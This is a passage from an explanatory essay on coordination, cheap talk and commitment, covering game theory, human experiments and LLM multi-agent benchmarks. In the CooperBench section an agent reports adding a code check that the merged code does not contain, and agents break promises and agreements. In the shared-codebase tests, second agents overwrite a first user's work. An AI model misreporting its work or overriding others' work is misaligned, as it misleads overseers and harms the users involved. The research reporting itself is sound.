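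More rounds bring the match rate closer to 2/3 but never past it. In this equilibrium, each agent is always willing to give way, and giving way never yields more than 1. Each agent therefore averages at most 1, and the two together average at most 2. Since every match gives them a total of 3, they match at most 2/3 of the time.

The maximum coordination rate falls as the conflict grows. If the favourite match pays a and the other match pays b, the same reasoning puts it at 2b/(a + b). With payoffs of 9 and 1, agents match 18% of the time without talking and at most 20% of the time with unlimited talk. Rasmusen (2001), in *Notes on Item 30*, points out that Farrell's result depends on a similar assumption, that a firm staying out of the market gains something when the other firm enters. Without that gain, neither side would offer to give way.

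### Considerate agents that talk

The same calculation works for agents that care about each other, once their payoffs include the altruism weight α. The table gives the coordination rate in the standard game.

| Rounds of talk | α = 0 or 1 | α = 1/4 or 3/4 | α = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 49% | 50% |
| One | 62% | 72% | 75% |
| Two | 66% | 81% | 88% |
| Three | 67% | 83% | 94% |
| No limit | 67% | 83% | 100% |

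Agents with α = 1/2 don't mind which match they reach, so they announce each option half the time. Each round of talk resolves half of their remaining clashes, so the failure rate falls from 1/2 without talk to 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 over three rounds. Concern for the other agent lowers the failure rate by 27 percentage points with three rounds of talk, compared with only five or six without talk.

At α = 1 the ceiling is 2/3 again. Each agent now prefers the other's favourite and announces it four times in five, so when they clash, typically both have offered to give way and neither will accept. This supports Kay's suspicion that Della and Jim might have talked without settling who should make the sacrifice. It also fits Farrell's conclusion that talk cannot bring complete coordination if there is even a small amount of conflict. Two selfless agents are in conflict because each wants the other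 to have the better outcome.

The ceiling applies to agents that announce plans and learn nothing from a clash. Farrell and Rabin mention a way around it. Each agent says "odd" or "even" at random, and both choose A if the words are the same and B if they differ. The agents then always match and average 1.5 each. If both speak at the same moment, neither can rig the result, because the other's word is random. Farrell and Rabin doubt that a couple deciding how to spend the evening would talk like this, since each would argue for what they wanted. A designer who can give both agents the rule in advance avoids that problem.

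### What people do with one speaker or two

The experiment by Cooper and colleagues compared four arrangements in a game much like the standard one. Crawford reports how often the players matched:

| Talk before the choice | Coordination rate |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| Both players announce, one round | 55% |
| Both players announce, three rounds | 63% |
| One player announces | 95% |

Crawford considers these results very close to what Farrell's analysis predicts. Farrell and Rabin caution that two-way talk might do somewhat better in the standard game than it did here. Many players announced plans that they would have had no reason to carry out, apparently hoping for a high payoff that no equilibrium offered, and the standard game has no such payoff.

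Players coordinate well when only one of them speaks, because only one plan is proposed. The listener's best response is to follow it, and the speaker knows this. However, the speaker nearly always gets its preferred outcome. Choosing the speaker at random would even this out over many plays.

A suggestion from outside the game can also help players coordinate. Crawford describes an experiment by Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio in which players could not talk but saw a public suggestion that they were free to ignore. When the suggestion was efficient and treated both players alike, they coordinated 98% of the time, compared with 40% when there was no suggestion. When it favoured one side, the rate was 16%. That fits Feltovich and Gürdal's point about players who dislike inequality.

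### When two speakers do better

The advantage of a single speaker can disappear in games where the agents agree about the best outcome but don't trust each other to aim for it. In a Stag Hunt, for example, each hunter worries about being left to hunt the stag alone. *Communication in coordination games* (1992), a follow-up by Cooper's team, included a game of this type. According to Crawford, players reached the better outcome almost never without talk, 53% of the time with one speaker and 90% with two. When both players speak, each hears the other's intention, a reassurance that a lone speaker doesn't get.

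The economist Robert Aumann objected that reassurance of this kind can be worthless. Consider Farrell and Rabin's version of his example:

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If Artemis hunts rabbits, she gets 8 when Calliope hunts the stag and 7 when Calliope also hunts rabbits. Artemis therefore wants Calliope to hunt the stag even when she plans to hunt rabbits herself. "I'll hunt the stag" is self-committing but not self-signaling, because Artemis would say it whatever she planned to hunt, so Calliope learns nothing from it. Calliope should hunt the stag only if she thinks Artemis has more than a 7/8 chance of doing the same.

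Farrell and Rabin accepted the logic but suspected that talk would help anyway, and the evidence mostly supports them. In the 1992 game, a player who chose the safe option earned the same whatever the other did, so players had nothing to gain by misleading each other. Clark, Kay and Sefton changed the payoffs so that a player choosing the safe option wanted the other to take the risk, as Artemis does. Talk then helped much less, but it still helped. According to *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998), players chose the risky option 42% of the time with talk and 19% without it, although they announced it 81% of the time. When both players had announced it, they followed through in 50% of cases, compared with 96% under the original payoffs.

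Charness's own experiment, with students in Barcelona, let only one member of each pair send a message. Pairs reached the better outcome in 86% of plays when the sender wrote a message and then chose an action, and in 19% when nobody could send a message. Charness also reversed the order, so that the sender chose an action before writing the message, and everyone knew the order. Pairs then reached the better outcome only 46% of the time after a message promising the risky option, and the results were not statistically distinguishable from those without messages.

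The reversal gave the speaker no new way to profit from a lie. It probably made both players see the message as an attempt to promote a decision already made. The experiment suggests that agents should exchange messages before they settle on an action, and should know that their partners are doing the same. This advice has limits. In a Prisoner's Dilemma that Charness ran as a check, 80% of speakers promised to cooperate, but about 90% of choices by speakers and listeners alike were defections.

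### How far ahead the agents think

In *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, Ellingsen and Östling (2009) explain both patterns with the level-k model. They assume that instinctive players choose at random and say truthfully what they will do. They also assume that players prefer the truth when a lie would gain them nothing.

In the Battle of the Sexes, a level-1 speaker expects the listener to choose at random, so it picks its own favourite and says so. A level-2 speaker does the same because it expects the listener to follow. Listeners at every level believe the message, so the players always coordinate when only one of them speaks. This fits Cooper's one-way treatment, in which only 2% of speakers announced that they would give way.

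If both agents speak, the outcome depends on how many steps ahead each one thinks. Level-1 agents adapt to what they hear and cannot predict their own choice, so they announce an option at random. When their announcements clash, each switches to the option the other named, so two level-1 agents match only half the time. Level-2 agents expect their partners to adapt, so they both insist on the option they announced. Level-3 agents expect their partners to insist, so they both give way. After a clash, an agent that thinks one step further than its partner will match it, but two agents at the same level will not.

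If nobody can talk in the Stag Hunt above, every player beyond the instinctive level hunts rabbits. When only one player can speak, a level-1 speaker says it will hunt rabbits and does so, because it expects the listener to choose at random. When both speak, a level-1 player hunts the stag if the other says it will, and players at higher levels always hunt the stag. Ellingsen and Östling calculate that players earn more on average when both speak than when only one does, provided that fewer than two-thirds of the players are at level 1.

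In one version of Chicken, the model predicts that talk improves coordination but lowers payoffs. Suppose two agents get 2.5 each if both give way, while in a match, where only one gives way, that agent gets 1 and the other gets 3. Without talk, most level-1 and level-3 agents give way, and they get 2.5 each when paired with another agent that does the same. With one speaker, agents always reach a match, and their average payoff is 2. If fewer than a third of the agents are at level 2, the average payoff is higher without talk.

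### Turning a clash into a decision

The agents in these models know each other's preferences. In *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values*, Heller and Kuzmics (2022) study agents whose preferences are private. In their example, two pedestrians meet face to face, and each prefers to pass on a particular side, depending on where they are going next.

Many equilibria are possible, including some where the pedestrians ignore each other's signals and often collide. Heller and Kuzmics keep only those in which another chance to talk would not let the agents move to a different equilibrium that made some better off and none worse off. They prove that in these equilibria the agents never miscoordinate, they use the side they both prefer if there is one, and they reveal which side they prefer but not how strongly.

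When the agents prefer different sides, a fallback rule decides. If the rule is "if we disagree, go left", one simple signal from each agent is enough. The rule might also be a joint lottery that reuses the odd-or-even method. Each agent includes a random 0 or 1 in its message, and the pair goes left if the digits differ and right if they match.

Farrell's agents fail a third of the time however long they talk, because they treat conflicting plans as if nobody had spoken. These agents never fail, because they settle a conflict with a rule they both know. In the standard game the agents always disagree, so announcing their preferences tells them nothing new, and the fallback rule alone produces coordination. Heller and Kuzmics expect such rules to emerge through long negotiation or long social experience. Agents that meet once have neither, so their designers would have to supply the rule.

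Avoiding all miscoordination doesn't always give the highest average payoff. Heller and Kuzmics describe a case in which some agents care a great deal about which side they use and others hardly care. The equilibria that survive further talk give an average payoff of about 0.60. Another equilibrium gives about 0.63 by letting two agents with strong, opposite preferences sometimes miscoordinate. The risk of miscoordination stops agents with weak preferences from pretending that theirs are strong, so the agents who care most get the side they prefer more often. Park (2002), in *Cheap-Talk Coordination of Entry by Privately Informed Firms*, finds that talk alone can let firms with private information reach an efficient outcome in every case, and that speaking in turn allows a greater variety of efficient outcomes than speaking at the same time.

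### Honest messages can still leave a tie

Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*, studied talk about preferences among 144 students at the University of York. Each student earned 1 for matching on their favourite option and either 0.65 (a 60% chance) or 0.9 for matching on the other, and only that student knew which. If their figures differed, the pair would earn most by matching on the favourite of the student with the lower figure. Before choosing, one student, both or neither could announce their figure, truthfully or not.

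A selfish speaker should always claim 0.65, because admitting to 0.9 amounts to volunteering to give way. Even so, about 80% of announcements were true, and 79% of lone speakers with 0.9 admitted it. Pairs matched 69% of the time with one speaker, 63% with two and 52% with none.

When both students could speak and told the truth, they matched in 80% of plays if their figures differed, because the announcements identified who should give way. If their figures were the same, they matched in only 52%, no better than students who could not talk, as they had no rule for breaking the tie. With one speaker there was no tie to break, because the pair could base both choices on that speaker's figure.

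The advantage of one speaker over two is less certain than the benefit of talking at all. The average payoff was higher with one speaker, but the difference across all 20 rounds was significant only at the 10% level. It was clearer in the second half, when the students had more experience. Results with one speaker were much worse here than in Cooper's experiment, probably because the students announced a figure rather than a plan, and the listener had to work out what the speaker would do given that figure.

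### Five agents sharing forks

In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) gave LLMs a coordination problem that computer scientists have studied since the 1960s. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If everyone picks up the fork on their left, no forks are left on the table and nobody can eat, which programmers call a deadlock.

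Five copies of a model played for up to 30 steps. At each step, every copy could take the left fork, take the right fork, release its forks or wait. A copy that held two forks ate automatically and put them back. Hasan and BusiReddyGari counted a deadlock as soon as all the forks were in use and no copy held two, even though a copy could have released its fork at the next step. They also counted a deadlock whenever the group ran out of time before every copy had eaten enough.

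The table shows how often each model deadlocked when the copies could not talk. It includes a program that chose at random, for comparison. The last column gives the group's meals per step when all copies acted at once.

| Agent | Deadlock, acting at once | Deadlock, acting in turn | Meals per step, acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% | 0.46 |
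| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% | 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% | 0.15 |
| Random choice | 13.3% | 0% | 0.30 |

No model deadlocked less often than random choice. However, each figure comes from only 20 or 30 runs, so the 95% interval for GPT-5.2 is 11% to 47%, which overlaps the interval for random choice. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 deadlocked more often than random choice but produced about 50% more meals.

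Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the rules for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that had done worst. In these tests, all the copies acted at the same time.

| Change | Runs | Deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages | 30 | 86.7% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 20 | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 20 | 5% | 0.53 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 20 | 85% | 0.15 |
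| Memory of the last five steps | 20 | 90% | 0.27 |
| Memory of three steps and one round of messages | 20 | 80% | 0.17 |
| Prompt that leaves out the goal | 20 | 100% | 0 |
| Prompt to predict the neighbours | 20 | 5% | 0.59 |
| Prompt to wait sometimes before taking a fork | 20 | 0% | 0.28 |
| Prompt with a rule for odd and even numbers | 20 | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ten agents instead of five | 30 | 10% | 1.11 |

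One round of messages made no detectable difference, while three rounds eliminated deadlock in all 20 runs. Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that one round is too few for the agents to settle on different roles. That is possible, but the change is much more abrupt than anything in Farrell's model, and it could also come from differences between the prompts. In the one-round version, each copy is asked for a message and an action in the same reply, so its neighbours could read the message only after it had acted. In the three-round version, the copies discuss their plans before anyone acts, and they are also asked what they would like their neighbours to do.

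If the prompts worked as printed, the one-round copies did not really talk before choosing. A test with one separate round of discussion would show whether the number of rounds matters or only the timing. Llama 4 Maverick deadlocked in 93.3% of runs in the one-round version and 76.7% without messages, though with 30 runs of each, the difference could be due to chance.

In the three-round version, Gemini's copies did what they had said they would do about 76% of the time, which was often enough for them to keep eating. The discussion required four to five times as many calls to the model.

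### Instructions, group size and turns

Gemini did just as well without talking when the prompt told it how to break the symmetry. In the most productive version, even-numbered copies took the right fork first and odd-numbered copies took the left. Some neighbours therefore reach first for the same fork, and the one that misses it waits without holding a fork, so the five copies can never all hold one fork each. Every run of this version produced the same number of meals, but the copies shared them less equally than in any other version.

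Telling the copies to sometimes wait also prevented deadlock, but it left many turns idle. The prompt to predict the neighbours worked nearly as well as either rule, which is surprising because prediction worked badly for Yuan and colleagues' agents when they had to separate. However, the prompt also included advice to consider waiting if everyone was likely to reach for a fork at once, which may explain much of its success.

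Doubling the group from five agents to ten reduced deadlocks for every agent tested. The deadlock rate fell from 90% to 10% for Gemini, from 76.7% to 16.7% for Llama and from 13.3% to zero for random choice. A deadlock requires every agent at the table to hold exactly one fork, which is less likely with ten agents if their choices vary. A larger group does not help if the agents behave identically, because ten copies that all reach left at the same moment will still deadlock every time.

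Acting in turn solved the problem for three of the five models, and even for the random program. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 still failed because they waited too much. In its deadlocked runs, Claude waited on about 36% of its moves, compared with 11% for Gemini under the same rules. Claude's copies held on to single forks until they ran out of time. Hasan and BusiReddyGari suggest explicitly telling such models to wait less, but did not test this.

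They conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether the agents coordinate, but their results support a weaker claim. The protocol made a very large difference to Gemini, but Gemini was the only model they tested with several rounds of messages, with memory or with different prompts, and zero deadlocks in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 16%. The model mattered too. Under identical rules, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in a quarter of its runs and Gemini in nine-tenths. Claude deadlocked in more than half of its runs even when the agents took turns, although taking turns was enough for a program choosing at random.

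## Adding commitment or an order of moves

A speaker can announce one action and take another, so the listener has to decide whether to believe the message. A binding commitment that the listener can see removes that doubt.

### One visible first move

Suppose agent 1 in the standard game chooses first, cannot change its choice, and lets agent 2 see it. Agent 2 then does best by matching that choice, so agent 1 picks the match it prefers, A. The coordination rate rises from 4/9 to 100%.

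Both agents gain, because they now get 2 and 1 instead of the 2/3 that each expects in the mixed equilibrium. Most of the gain goes to agent 1, and its share grows as the conflict does. With payoffs of 9 and 1, agent 1 goes from 0.9 to 9, while agent 2 goes from 0.9 to 1. A follower always does at least slightly better than in the mixed equilibrium, so it too has a reason to accept the arrangement.

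Concern for the other agent does no harm here. If agent 1's altruism weight is above 1/2, it chooses B for agent 2's sake, and agent 2 sees this and chooses B too.

Commitment also works in Aumann's Stag Hunt, where Artemis saying she will hunt the stag doesn't prove that she will. If Calliope sees Artemis set off after the stag and knows she can't turn back, Calliope gets 9 by joining her and 8 by hunting rabbits. Moving first doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a suspect who visibly stays quiet only makes it safe for the other to inform.

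Economists usually illustrate commitment with a firm that builds a large factory to keep rivals out of its market. Brandts, Cabrales and Charness note that this example appears in virtually every textbook on the subject, although there is little evidence that established firms do it.

### When both agents can commit

If both agents can commit at the same moment, the original problem returns. Suppose each agent in the standard game can lock in its own favourite, lock in its partner's, or wait. An agent that waits matches whatever its partner has locked in. If both wait, they play the mixed equilibrium, which gives each an expected payoff of 2/3.

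Agents with nothing to tell them apart must use the same probabilities. In equilibrium, each locks in its own favourite with probability 8/15, locks in its partner's with probability 1/15 and waits with probability 6/15. All three choices then have the same expected payoff:

- Locking in its own favourite pays 2 unless the partner does the same, which gives 2 × 7/15 = 14/15.
- Locking in the partner's favourite pays 1 unless the partner makes the same courteous choice, which gives 1 × 14/15 = 14/15.
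- Waiting pays 1 × 8/15 + 2 × 1/15 + 2/3 × 6/15 = 14/15.

The agents match 62% of the time, as often as they do after one round in which both announce a plan. Commitments are firmer than announcements, but when both agents lock in their own favourites, as they do in 28% of plays, neither can then give way. Two fully selfless agents would match equally often, and in 28% of plays they would clash because each had locked in its partner's favourite.

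Polite agents can also fail because neither uses the right to go first. If each follows the rule "let the other go first, then match", both wait. The rule works with a partner that is willing to start, so testing it only with such partners won't reveal the fault. A designer therefore has to decide which agent may commit and what happens if that agent doesn't.

### Rule, lot or rotation

A fixed rule can give the right to one agent permanently, a lottery can assign it each time, or the agents can take turns.

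| Method | Average payoffs in the standard game | What both agents must know |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 2 and 1 | Which agent the rule names |
| Lot | 1.5 each | The result of the same draw |
| Rotation | 1.5 each, over an even number of rounds | Whose turn it is |

A fixed rule needs the least information and, like a right-of-way rule, works between strangers, but the same agent gains every time. Drawing lots is fair even in a single meeting, provided both agents see the same draw, while rotation is fair only if the agents meet again.

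Rotation is also the most fragile of the three if an agent misses a round, because the error carries into later rounds, whereas a misread lottery spoils only one. Suppose agent 1's count falls one behind agent 2's. In the next round both may think it is their own turn, and in the round after that both will think it is the other's. They will keep alternating between both insisting and both deferring until something corrects the count.

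Taking turns ignores how much each agent needs its turn. *It's My Turn . . . Please, After You* (Kaplan and Ruffle, 2004) studies a game in which two players repeatedly decide whether to enter, and only each player knows what entry is worth to it that time. They can cooperate by taking turns, or each can enter only when its own value is high. The second method takes need into account, but both players may enter at once, or neither may. Suppose two agents share a machine that only one can use, and using it is worth 1 or 3 to each agent with equal probability. Taking turns yields 2 per round on average. If each agent claims the machine only when it is worth 3, exactly one claims it half the time, so the average is 1.5 if clashes are worth nothing.

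Under any of these methods, the agent with the right may be slow or may have crashed, so the right should pass to the other agent after a stated time.

### Moving first and being seen to move first

Game theory treats an unseen earlier move as if it were simultaneous, so the order alone should make no difference.

Weber, Camerer and Knez (2004), in *Timing and Virtual Observability in Ultimatum Bargaining and "Weak Link" Coordination Games*, describe earlier studies in which knowing who moved first changed how people played, even though they couldn't see the move. One explanation, virtual observability, is that people reason about an earlier move almost as if they could see it. Another is that the order singles out one player, which makes that player's favourite outcome the obvious one. To separate the two explanations, Weber and colleagues included the weak-link game, in which the order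 favours no particular outcome. Timing still affected behaviour in that game, but not substantially. Telling agents who goes first, without also telling them what the order means, is therefore a poor substitute for showing them the move.

Agents can also fail to coordinate when a move takes time to become visible. Suppose each of two agents waits a random time between zero and ten seconds and then commits, unless it has seen the other commit. If a commitment takes one second to become visible, both agents will commit 19% of the time. In nearly all of these cases, one agent committed first, but the other could not yet see it.

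An agent might also reveal its plan by turning down a guaranteed payoff. Suppose agent 1 can take a guaranteed 1.5 or play the standard game. Matching on B would give it only 1, so if it decides to play, agent 2 can infer that it is aiming for A. Economists call this forward induction. It requires no message, but agent 2 has to assume that agent 1 thought the choice through.

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993) tested this in *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games* by giving one player such an outside option. The option changed how people played, but the evidence for forward induction was limited. Part of the effect came from offering the option to only one player, which made that player stand out and created a focal point.

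A tester can separate these causes by changing the size of the outside option. If the option is worth only 0.5, agent 1's decision to play reveals nothing, because either match is worth more. Any remaining change in play must come from the asymmetry. If the option is worth 1.5, both causes can operate, so the difference in play between the two versions estimates what forward induction adds.

Later evidence also suggests caution. In an experiment reported by Nagel (2016), forward induction predicted one outcome, but the data fitted a different, focal and less risky equilibrium much better. A designer who wants agent 2 to know that agent 1 is aiming for A should have agent 1 choose A where agent 2 can see it.

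### Acknowledgements that never settle the matter

Visibility is harder to arrange when the channel can lose messages. Computer scientists illustrate this with the coordinated attack problem. Two generals camp on opposite hills and can win only by attacking together. General 1 sends a messenger with the order to attack at dawn, but the enemy may capture him. If the order arrives, general 2 knows the plan, but general 1 doesn't know that general 2 knows. General 2 therefore sends an acknowledgement, but the enemy may capture that messenger too, so general 2 doesn't know whether it arrived.

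More acknowledgements do not help. Suppose some exchange of messages guaranteed that the generals always acted alike and that they attacked after the last message arrived. The sender of the last message cannot tell whether it arrived, so the sender attacks either way. Since the generals always act alike, the recipient must also attack either way, so the last message was unnecessary. The same argument removes the message before it, and so on until the generals attack without exchanging any messages. They lack common knowledge of the plan, meaning that both know the plan, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

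In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein turned this into a game, usually called the electronic mail game, and showed that the doubt can stop rational agents from acting even after many successful messages. In a version with simple numbers, two agents can switch to a new file format. If the format is ready and both switch, each gains 1. An agent that switches alone, or before the format is ready, loses 2. An agent that doesn't switch gets nothing. The format is ready half the time, and only agent 1 can tell. When it is ready, agent 1's computer sends a message, and the two computers automatically acknowledge each message they receive until one is lost. The channel loses one message in ten.

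If agent 2 has received nothing, the format is probably not ready, so agent 2 doesn't switch. Suppose agent 1's computer has sent the message and received no acknowledgement. Either the channel lost the message, with probability 0.1, or it delivered the message and lost the acknowledgement, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The chance that agent 2 received nothing is therefore 0.1/0.19, or about 53%. Even if agent 2 would switch in the other case, agent 1 can expect at most (0.09/0.19) × 1 − (0.1/0.19) × 2 ≈ −0.58 from switching, so it doesn't switch either.

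If agent 2's first acknowledgement gets no reply, there is again a 53% chance that agent 1 never received it and so won't switch, which means agent 2 shouldn't switch either. The same reasoning applies at every later step. Neither agent switches even after twenty successful messages, when both know that the format is ready.

With these loss rates, the argument requires the penalty for acting alone to be more than 0.9 of the gain from acting together. It also depends on the acknowledgements. If agent 1's computer sends one message and agent 2's never replies, there is an equilibrium in which agent 1 switches whenever the format is ready and agent 2 switches whenever it gets the message. Agent 1's expected payoff from switching is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. If the computer sends three copies, the chance that none arrives is one in a thousand, and the expected payoff rises to 0.997. The agents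 still have no common knowledge, but they nearly always coordinate.

### Deadlines, defaults and a single record

Practical protocols tolerate a small risk of failure and specify in advance what each agent should do when it hears nothing. In the three-copy version of the game, agent 2's default is to keep the old format. A deadline sets when silence counts as an answer, as in "I'll edit this file unless you object by noon". The sender should choose a default that does little damage if an objection gets lost.

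Deadlines work only if the agents can keep track of them. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Temporal Awareness Failures in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 reached a deal in 4% of simulated negotiations when told only the overall time limit, and in 32% when also told the time remaining at each turn. When the limit was set in turns, the models tested reached a deal at least 95% of the time. A designer should therefore set deadlines in turns where possible, or have software enforce the time limit.

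Agents can avoid many acknowledgements by sharing a single record. To claim a task, an agent writes its name beside it, and the record accepts only the first name. An agent that isn't sure whether its claim succeeded can look it up. It needs to know that its partner will check the record before acting, but not whether its partner has already done so. Claims should expire in case an agent crashes, and an agent that has been out of contact should check that its claim is still valid before it resumes work.

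*Before the Pull Request* (2026) describes a tool of this kind for coding agents, which may otherwise pick the same task or repeat each other's fixes. The agents read and write shared task records stored with the code in git, the standard system for tracking changes to software. This requires no central server, but agents working from separate copies can claim the same task before the copies update, so such a system also needs a rule for which claim counts. In *Claim Plane* (2026), a fixed procedure determines before any editing begins whether two agents' claims to change the code can coexist.

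### Coding agents on one codebase

Software development is a demanding test of promises, because each agent makes hundreds of small choices that its partner cannot see. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of LLM agents 652 tasks from 12 open-source code libraries. Each agent had to add a different feature to its own copy of the code, and could message its partner at any time. The two features were compatible but often required changes to the same code. The researchers then merged the two copies and tested both features.

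Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent that did both jobs. The single agent could read both feature descriptions, so having to share information contributed to the gap, as did failing to act on it. In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

Talking reduced conflicting edits for most models but didn't significantly change any model's success rate, even though agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on it. Pairs whose first message contained a plan had conflicts in 29% of tasks, compared with 51% for other pairs. In one failed task, the agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code should use, so their edits didn't conflict but the program still didn't work.

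The researchers read through 50 failures and assigned each a main cause:

| Cause | What went wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | An agent explained what it was doing, but its partner acted as if it were not doing it | 42% |
| Commitment | An agent broke a promise, or made one that its partner could not check | 32% |
| Communication | An agent did not pass on its plans or answer a question | 26% |

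With only 50 cases, the order of the three causes is uncertain. But in most of these failures the agents had exchanged the relevant information or made a promise, which helps explain why access to messages helped so little. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the merged code didn't contain the check. Its partner couldn't see the agent's copy of the code and had to rely on the report.

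Newer results show the same gap and a way to close it. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, excluded 183 of CooperBench's tasks as broken. If no pair had passed any of those, the pairs' original 25% success rate would be about 35% on the usable tasks, and the single agent's rate would rise in proportion. On 47 tasks where every arrangement used the same model, a single agent succeeded 26 times and ordinary pairs did so less often. Pairs using Relic, a system in which agents adopt working rules that software then enforces, succeeded 28 times. The difference between 28 and 26 could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude that these pairs kept up with a single agent.

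Both the content of the rules and their enforcement seem to matter. In another test, Du and colleagues gave new teams rules that earlier teams had developed, such as having someone review a change to a shared interface before merging it. The teams' software passed 25.4% of checks with no inherited rules, 34.6% when the agents could only read the rules, and 41.2% when a program also enforced them.

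### Taking turns on the same code

Setting an order of moves can recover much of the performance that pairs of agents lose. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave two agents separate requests from different users. "Contradictory" requests called for clashing changes to the same code, although a careful programmer could satisfy both. "Complementary" requests required the agents to agree on how their parts would connect. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both users across 85 tasks.

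| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two at once, aware of each other | 26% | 60% |
| Two at once, with messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two at once, with messages and each other's requests | 56% | 83% |

Taking turns used about as much computation as working at the same time, though the second agent had to wait. Six combinations of other models and software showed the same pattern. On contradictory requests, they averaged 19% when two agents worked at the same time and 60% when the agents took turns. One agent given both requests also averaged 60%. Mediratta and colleagues point out that a queue becomes impractical when hundreds of agents need the same code.

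Messages alone did little, partly because agents read most of them too late to affect their first edits, or not at all. Agents usually wrote to each other before editing, but recipients read only 21% to 23% of the messages before making their first edit and never read about a third.

Once each agent could see the other's request, the agents named an owner for the disputed code in 85% of conversations about contradictory requests. Runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% without one. Some other runs failed even though the agents had agreed on a correct design, because each left the merging to the other.

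Moving first also had a weakness in the tests where agents worked in sequence. In the standard game the first agent has the advantage because its choice is irreversible, but in these tests the second agent could rewrite the first agent's code. When it did, the first user's request passed its tests in 37% of runs, compared with 73% otherwise. Letting agents see who had made the earlier edits doubled the rate of overwriting, from 15% to 30% of handovers. The transcripts suggest that agents often compared those edits with their own instructions and took them for mistakes. The first agent's move was highly visible, but it didn't bind the second agent. A designer could make it binding by rejecting any later change that fails the first agent's tests.

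### Forming a joint plan and keeping to it

*When Plans Collide* divides joint planning into three stages, based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared intention. Agents first learn what they need to know about each other, then commit to a joint plan, and finally carry out their parts. In the paper's negotiation game, LLM agents could find the best plan alone but consistently failed to reach it in pairs. They disclosed too little, settled on proposals made before either knew enough, and abandoned plans they had agreed to.

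In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) ran 720 four-round games of the same kind with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Two agents buy materials from a common stock for private projects. Each can send up to five messages before they both buy at the same time. If they try to buy more than the stock holds, both get nothing.

When the agents' goals conflicted most, talking raised their joint reward from 18% to 63% of the maximum. But they still overdrew the stock in 15.7% of all rounds, and an LLM judge found a broken agreement in 41.7% of those rounds. The judge agreed only moderately with human readers, so that figure is approximate. Some agents worked out a new purchase without referring to the split they had proposed themselves. Others noticed a more rewarding option and took it, even though exceeding the stock would leave them with nothing.

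The agents also rarely took turns getting the larger reward. The higher earner changed from one round to the next 16.3% of the time, and alternation lasted for all four rounds in only 2.2% of cases. A designer who wants agents to take turns should therefore write that into the rules.

For one pair of models, Yao and colleagues revealed both agents' projects from the start, which largely removed the need for the first stage of planning. The joint reward rose from 80% to 85% of the maximum, but the agents reached the best plan no more often. After settling on a poor plan that didn't overdraw the stock, they repeated it 47% of the time, up from 23%. The share of rounds with broken agreements fell only slightly, from 14.8% to 13.8%. Software that turned the agreed quantities directly into purchases would have prevented broken agreements, but it would also have made the poor plans binding.
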